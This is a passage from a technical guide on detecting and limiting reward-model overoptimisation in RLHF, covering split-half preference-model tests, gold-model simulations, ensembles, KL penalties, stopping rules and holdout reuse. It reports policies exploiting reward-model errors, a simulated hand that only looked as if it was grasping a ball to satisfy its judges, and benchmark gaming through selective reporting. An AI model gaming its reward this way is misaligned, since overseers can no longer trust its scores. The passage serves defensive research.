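All of these graders give estimates, so when two disagree, either could be wrong. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulation by treating the scores of a gold model, the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers set aside 10% of these labels to measure the proxies' accuracy.

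With d = √KL, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

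The paper's main text doesn't give the position of the peaks, but they follow from setting the slopes to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α / (2β), with a gain of α² / (4β)

It is back at its starting level when d = α/β, which is twice as far out and corresponds to four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

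d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × exp(α/β − 1)

The score returns to its starting level when d = exp(α/β). This is e times as far out, or about 7.4 times the KL.

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, and the gain is 1.8. If β is 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain rises to 3.1. A team that fits the formula to the early part of a run could therefore be badly wrong about when to stop. This sensitivity also helps explain why larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could stay the same for every proxy size while β fell as the proxies grew, which makes the peak later and higher.

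Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as reflecting different kinds of error. In their view, selection on ordinary noise, as in the noisy-proxy formula, makes the gold score's initial slope lower than the proxy's. They interpret β as mostly reflecting error on unfamiliar responses, which they blame for the gold score's eventual fall.

### The gold model compared with a test PM

Both the gold model and a test PM score a policy that was optimised against a different reward model, and their curves can look similar. But the gold score is the truth by definition, so the gap between it and the proxy score contains all of the proxy's error. The gap between a train PM and a test PM omits the error they share and includes the test PM's own noise. In the earlier best-of-16 example, a gold model would have shown the true rise of 1.06 instead of the test PM's 1.41.

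However, the simulation measures overoptimisation of a model's preferences, which are not quite a person's. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people really want as its main limitation. They cite an earlier robotics experiment in which a simulated hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that was enough to satisfy the people judging it. The simulation cannot reproduce this kind of failure, because the model that provides the labels also defines the correct answer.

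The simulation has other limits:

- The gold model and its proxies had the same architecture, and reward models tend to make correlated errors, so the results may not carry over to human labels.
- The gold model labelled without noise. When the researchers sampled labels from its preference probabilities instead, their results became noisier.
- The policies weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for models that are.

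A team can still use this set-up to rehearse its own split-half test. The team would have a large reward model label its prompts, split those labels in half, train one PM on each half, and check whether the test PM's score starts to fall when the gold score does. The test will probably look more reliable in rehearsal than it would with human labels, because gold labels contain no human biases for both halves to share.

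The team could plant known biases in a split-half rehearsal. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants them in a training judge so that the researchers know what the policy is exploiting. In the rehearsal, a planted preference for exclamation marks, for example, should produce a gap if it is only in the train half, and little or no gap if it is in both halves.

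### Asking people

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy saved during training, which they call a rigorous test. They did this for their final models, which had trained on all the available data. Each worker chatted with two snapshots at once and chose between their replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The researchers counted the clear choices as wins and found the Elo scores that made those wins most probable.

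The snapshots improved a good deal during training, but by much less than the PM had predicted. To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared four measurements of the same improvement:

| Measurement | Conversations | Source of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive PM prediction | Held-out prompts, where the policy writes only the final reply | The PM's average score |
| Mean PM score on crowdworker data | The crowdworkers' conversations with the snapshots | The PM's average score |
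| PM ranking on crowdworker data | The same crowdworker conversations | Win rates when the PM picks the better reply |
| Crowdworker preferences | The same crowdworker conversations | Win rates from the crowdworkers' own choices |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. The first change, from held-out prompts to the crowdworkers' conversations, accounted for a significant part of the discrepancy. The snapshots' PM scores improved less on those conversations than on the held-out prompts, and this comparison doesn't use the crowdworkers' choices.

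Each held-out prompt was an existing conversation with other models, to which the policy added one reply. In the crowdworker test, by contrast, every earlier reply came from one of the two snapshots. One possible reason for the smaller improvement is that a weaker snapshot could build on the stronger one's good replies.

The second change tests whether adding up score differences exaggerates large improvements. If snapshot A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 above C, the scores imply that people prefer A to C 98% of the time. The real figure could be lower even if both 2-point differences are accurate. The change made no significant difference to the results.

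The remaining gap, between the third and fourth rows, arises because the PM's choices differ from people's on the same replies. Bai and colleagues show their figures only in a graph, so suppose, for illustration, that the four were 300, 200, 195 and 150 Elo points. A team that compared only the first and last would conclude that its policy had gained 150 points by exploiting the PM's errors, when only 45 of them came from the PM's choices.

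A split-half test wouldn't reveal the change in conversations either, since both PMs score the same prompts. If the team wants people to check the PMs, it should show them the same responses that the PMs scored. If it wants to know how good the policy is in use, it should have people hold new conversations with the policy. These are separate studies, and a difference between their results doesn't show that either is wrong.

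### How many comparisons, and whose

A small study with people can be enough to decide between two PMs. In the last step of the invented run described earlier, the train PM's score rose by 1 and the test PM's fell by 0.15. If the scores are calibrated, the train PM predicts that people will prefer the newer checkpoint about 73% of the time, and the test PM predicts about 46%. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which should be small enough to show which PM is closer. To have an 80% chance of showing that the newer checkpoint is worse, and not just equal, the study would need about 1,400 comparisons.

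A step where the PMs agree is also worth testing. In the first step of that run, they predicted preference rates of 73% and 69% for the newer checkpoint. If people chose it only 55% of the time, both predictions would be too high, and the split-half test would not have detected the error.

The choice of judges matters as much as their number. New judgements from the original annotators will repeat their biases, such as a preference for dead links. Bai and colleagues also tested their PMs on comparisons written to have a known better answer. In one, about US presidential elections, the better reply is an admission of not knowing, and the worse is a fluent explanation with subtle errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The PMs strongly preferred the worse reply, and the three comparisons on which they were most confidently wrong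 all involved similar failures of honesty.

Hurried readers might well make the same choice. On the full set of comparisons, the largest PM was right 86% of the time, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people. For factual answers, a few dozen comparisons by someone with the time and knowledge to check them may therefore be more useful than several hundred quick ones.

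### Which check detects which error

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, although prices vary a lot with the task.

| Check | Quirks of one PM's labels or seed | Biases of the original annotators | Errors from the base model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half test PM | Yes | Only those that differ between the halves | Only if the test PM has a different base | Shared errors |
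| Outside reward model | Yes | If its labels came from people with other biases | If its base is different | May measure a different goal |
| Held-out program tests | If they make the code fail | If they make the code fail | If they make the code fail | Random held-out tests can miss shortcuts |
| Stronger judge, same rubric or guidelines | Yes | Some | Some | Misses whatever the instructions leave out |
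| Stronger judge, no rubric or guidelines | Yes | Some | Some | The judge's own tastes |
| Simulation with a gold model | Shows their typical size | No | Some | Doesn't test the real policy |
| New comparisons by similar annotators | Yes | No | Yes | Repeats the annotators' mistakes |
| Comparisons by experts with time to check | Yes | Many | Yes | Slow, and small samples miss rare faults |

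## Acting on the result without using up the test model

A team can respond to a bad split-half result by stopping training earlier, combining several preference models (PMs) or collecting new labels, and there is evidence for all three. But any choice based on the test PM's score also favours whatever the test PM overrates, so the score becomes less trustworthy the more the team uses it.

### Stopping before the gains fade

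In the invented run described earlier, the test PM's score peaked at the third checkpoint, but the second is the safer choice. The step from the second to the third had a ratio of only 0.35, whereas ordinary selection would give 0.80. The test PM's score also includes errors that both PMs share, so quality may have peaked before the score did.

The team gives up at most 0.35 points on the test PM's scale by stopping at the second checkpoint. If that difference is real and the scores are calibrated, people should prefer the third checkpoint to the second about 59% of the time. Around 260 comparisons would give the team an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

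If training has already caused overoptimisation, returning to a saved checkpoint is better than trying to correct the policy with more training. Wolf and colleagues simulated training over several rounds and found that overoptimised policies were hard to recover, even with a new PM trained on fresh labels.

Nobody seems to have tested a stopping rule based on a split-half gap, but similar rules have done well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7B policy. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above one trained with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs according to their scores on downstream tasks. It has been tested only in simulation, where 98% of its stops were correct and it halted only 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules, such as stopping every run at a fixed point, either halted far too many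 healthy runs or caught about half as many bad ones.

### Whether a KL penalty does the same job

Gao and colleagues compare the KL penalty in their simulation to early stopping, because the penalty only made the gold score level off earlier. This suggests that a team that can stop at the right checkpoint gains nothing from the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used early stopping in every run and measured how often the policy's responses beat reference responses:

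| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | With KL penalty | With gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation, proposed by Ackermann and colleagues, steers the policy away from parameter values where a small change would sharply alter the reward. The KL penalty added 4 to 9 points to the result of early stopping alone. However, the same language model supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the comparison would miss that model's biases. The team also searched for the best strength of each penalty, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well by luck.

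Whether the penalty helps seems to depend on how easy the reward is to exploit. When a weak language model judged answers to maths problems, the penalty raised a 1.5B policy's true accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered a 0.5B policy's accuracy from 52% to 44%.

A KL penalty can also fail to prevent exploitation when the PM makes a few enormous errors, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues. Suppose the initial policy writes a certain worthless response once in a billion attempts, and the PM scores it 100 points above average. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average score by one point at a KL of only about 0.15 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain more than about 0.55 points at that KL.

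A light penalty with early stopping therefore seems a sensible default for learned PMs. The penalty doesn't replace the test PM, because it limits good and bad changes equally.

### Training against several preference models

If the gap comes mostly from the quirks of one PM, the policy can train against several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

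- the mean of all the scores
- the minimum, also called worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises responses that the PMs disagree about (λ here sets the size of this penalty, not the KL penalty).

Here is how they treat two invented responses, with λ = 0.5:

| | Scores from five PMs | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
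| Response B | 3.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

One PM badly overrates response B. That is enough for B to win on the mean, but A wins under the other two rules.

Coste and colleagues used a 7B gold model to label responses from a 1.4B policy, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. They trained each ensemble's five preference models on the same labels with different seeds. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single preference model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. They found no overoptimisation when they combined the five scores by taking the minimum or by penalising variance, but they did find it when they took the mean and the labels were noisy.

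With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest without notably lowering the final gold score. With a single PM, this took a coefficient of 0.2, which markedly lowered the score. Using four or five PMs worked about equally well, and better than using three.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results were less encouraging. Using human labels, they found only small differences between the rules, with the mean usually best or close to it and the minimum generally worse than the others. How the PMs differed mattered more. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, an ensemble of 3B PMs with different pretraining seeds beat the initial policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3% for the average single PM.

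The amount of selection may partly explain why the two studies disagree about the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues went no further than best-of-64, where the policy seldom produces a response that one PM greatly overrates. They also saw explicit reward hacking in reinforcement learning, most often with single PMs and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Even those ensembles didn't prevent exploits that all their members rewarded.

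Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that all three rules approximate one formula:

combined score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the first two terms of the series expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The rules therefore differ in caution, and a team can choose one to suit the noise in its labels.

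Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys PMs that share one backbone and differ only in their scoring layers, PMs that differ in small sets of added weights (LoRA), and single PMs made by averaging the weights of several. One of the studies it covers found that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate scoring layers.

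### Keeping the test PM out of the ensemble

Once the policy trains against the test PM, that PM's score is no longer a held-out check for overfitting. Adding the test PM to a training ensemble therefore means losing that check, even though its different training labels make it an attractive addition.

In the earlier best-of-16 example, the two PMs' scores had a correlation of 0.80. If the policy optimises the average of the train and test PMs, the test PM's expected gain ratio, measured against that average, is exactly 1.0. The gap disappears because the policy now exploits both PMs' errors. A new PM trained on unused labels would still show a ratio of about 0.89.

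To test an ensemble, the team should train all its members on the train half and leave the test PM alone. PMs trained on fewer labels performed worse for Coste and colleagues, so they gave every member all the training labels. For the same reason, it makes sense to vary the seeds or base models instead of dividing the train half further.

### Collecting labels on the new policy's responses

People have to label the optimised policy's responses to correct the PM's misjudgements, because stopping and ensembles add no new labels. Bai and colleagues repeatedly trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added those labels to the old ones, and trained new PMs and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected labels on responses from several snapshots at once.

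To check that the kind of label mattered as well as the number, they compared two 52B policies trained only for helpfulness with identical settings. One policy's PM was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial models. The other's was trained on the same number, split evenly between responses from the initial models, responses pre-selected by a PM, and responses from RLHF-trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful, though it comes from one pair of runs and from judges in the same pool as the labellers.

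Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much repeated rounds should help. Suppose k rounds together cover a distance d = √KL. Each covers d/k and gains (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d × (α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the distance into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With the earlier made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from a single round peaks at about 1.8. Splitting the same distance into two rounds would add 1.2, and going from three rounds to four would add only 0.5.

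This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. The assumptions can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the predicted gain would grow without limit. The extra rounds also don't reduce the losses from ordinary noise, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds with a gold model in place of people. Each of the four rounds added labels on 1,000 instructions. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or sampling a fixed number from all rounds. Restarting each policy from the initial one was the most robust choice. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level beyond about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive with all three ways of handling labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained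 after the fourth.

Pooling also quadrupled the number of labels, and the original number was so small that Gao and colleagues' PMs would have learned almost nothing from it. Part of pooling's advantage may therefore be specific to small datasets. Using only the latest labels kept the number of labels constant and still helped a good deal, so fresh responses clearly matter too.

A team that collects new labels should split them between the train and test halves the same way as the old ones. If all the new labels go to the train PM, the test PM will be scoring unfamiliar responses, and a gap between the two PMs could simply mean that the test PM is out of date.

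### Picking the best of 20 equally good runs

Suppose a team trains 20 equally good policies with different settings. Their test scores will still differ. If the choice of prompts adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.06 to each policy's average score, and the test PM's mistakes about each policy's habits add another with a standard deviation of 0.08, the combined standard deviation is 0.10.

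The highest of 20 independent normal draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winning run will therefore appear about 0.19 points better than the average run, although it is no better. With 5 runs the apparent advantage would be 0.12 points, and with 100 it would be 0.25.

Scoring the winner on fresh prompts only reduces its apparent lead from 0.19 to about 0.12, because prompt noise accounts for 36% of the variance. The remaining lead comes from the test PM's errors, which recur on every new set of prompts. Removing it requires scores from people or from a PM trained on unused labels.

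Choosing by test score can still help. If the runs' true quality also had a standard deviation of 0.10, the winner would lead the average run by 0.26 points, and half of that lead would reflect better quality. Reporting the whole lead as an improvement would overstate the gain. Checkpoints from a single run share many of their errors, so choosing among 20 of them should inflate the score less than choosing among 20 separate runs.

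This has happened on public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and published only the best result. In simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. In real submissions, even identical or nearly identical variants gave an advantage.

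Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give a more extreme example in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training set and the held-out set, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data. Because they had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, the score on that set no longer showed how well the classifier would do on new data. They list tuning settings and checking when to stop among the ways this happens in practice.

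### How quickly a test wears out

Ordinary reuse often does less damage than these examples suggest. Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that an analysis of more than 100 machine learning competitions found little severe overfitting to the test sets. When researchers repeated image-recognition benchmarks with new data, the accuracies changed but the models' relative progress stayed largely the same.

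One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear new records, which reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria. They attacked four language-model benchmarks, using either new records in the overall score or the separate task scores of each submission that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. The attack produced a false winner 95% of the time on average with the task scores, compared with 49% with the overall records. It's unclear how often normal development, without a deliberate attack, causes the same problem.

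A split-half test may become unreliable with repeated use sooner than a benchmark does, because fresh prompts don't remove the test PM's own errors. Breaking down its scores by prompt type helps to find errors the two PMs share, but it also gives the team more ways to tune towards the test PM's quirks. Detailed breakdowns are therefore better for diagnosing one run than for choosing among many.

### Saving a third portion of labels

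The most dependable remedy is to set aside a third portion of labels before training anything. The team uses the test PM to make its choices, then trains a final PM on the third portion and uses it once, to score the initial policy and the chosen one. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar separation for prompt tuning. They freeze a shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly split a fresh pool of questions, using one part to choose from the shortlist and the other to measure the result.

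With 140,000 comparisons, a 40:40:20 split gives the train and test PMs 56,000 each and the final PM 28,000. By Bai and colleagues' accuracy formula, the train and test PMs each lose at most about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy compared with splitting the data into equal halves, and the final PM loses at most 1.4. Because the final PM is weaker, its gain ratio needs its own expected starting value.

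If the team changes its settings because the final PM shows a problem, the third portion is no longer held out, so the next final check will need new labels or new human judgements.

### Limiting what the team sees

An easier precaution is to decide in advance how many runs and checkpoints the test PM will score, and what result will stop training. For example, the team might score eight checkpoints and choose the last one before two successive step ratios fall below half the expected value. The team should also record each time it checks the test PM's scores, including for runs it later abandons.

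Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout that allows many more looks. For each question the analyst asks, it works as follows:

1. Compute the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, return the training answer. The analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out answer with some random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
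4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failures grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

A team could imitate this with a script that hides the test PM's scores. If the test PM's gain is within, say, 0.15 points of the gain expected from the train PM, the script reports only a pass. Otherwise, it reports the gain with a little noise added and counts one of five allowed failures. This would limit how much anyone could tune to the test PM, but the mathematical guarantee wouldn't carry over, because it applies to averages over independent samples of data, not to the errors of a model trained on those samples.

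*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that a reusable holdout soon becomes unusable if many of the ideas tested are bad. Late checkpoints of an overoptimised run would nearly all fail, so the team should check them in order and stop at the first clear failure.

### From half the labels to all of them

The tested policy was trained against a preference model (PM) that was itself trained on half the labels. If the team releases that policy, the result applies to it directly. Many teams will instead want to train a new PM on all the labels and a new policy against it. The test PM would then share training labels with the new PM, so the team would have no independent PM for testing the new policy.

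The split-half result is then evidence for the method and settings, but only indirect evidence for the new policy. The extra labels should make the new PM somewhat more robust, but it will have its own quirks. The new policy may learn exploits that the tested one did not, so someone needs to read the new policy's responses too.

The safest choice is to stop the new run at about the KL where the tested run was still healthy, using the same algorithm and settings. If the team swapped the halves and ran the test twice, it should use the smaller of the two values. The larger dataset might allow further training, but how much is hard to calculate. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the coefficients α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the PM.

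A team that plans to retrain can save the third portion for this stage. It trains the final PM on the combined train and test halves, which are 80% of the labels, and checks the new policy with a PM trained on the remaining 20%. By the same formula, leaving out that 20% lowers the final PM's accuracy by at most about 0.3 points, a small loss in exchange for testing the policy that people will use.

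### What to report

A reader can judge a split-half test only if the report states:

- how many labels there were, where they came from, and whether the team split them by comparison, conversation, annotator or date
- how many annotators produced most of the labels, and whether they appear in both halves
- each PM's base model, size, seed and accuracy on held-out labels
- how the team put the scores on one scale, and the correlation between the PMs' scores for the initial policy's responses to the same prompt
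- the optimisation method, KL coefficient, response length limit, and source of the training and test prompts
- both PMs' gains and the KL at every checkpoint, with the expected gain ratio
- what the error bars cover: prompts only, or also seeds and splits
- how many runs, settings and checkpoints the test PM scored before the final choice, including abandoned ones
- the stopping rule, and whether the team set it before seeing any scores
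- which checks for shared errors the team made, who judged the responses, and what they found
- whether the released policy is the one tested or a later one trained on more labels.
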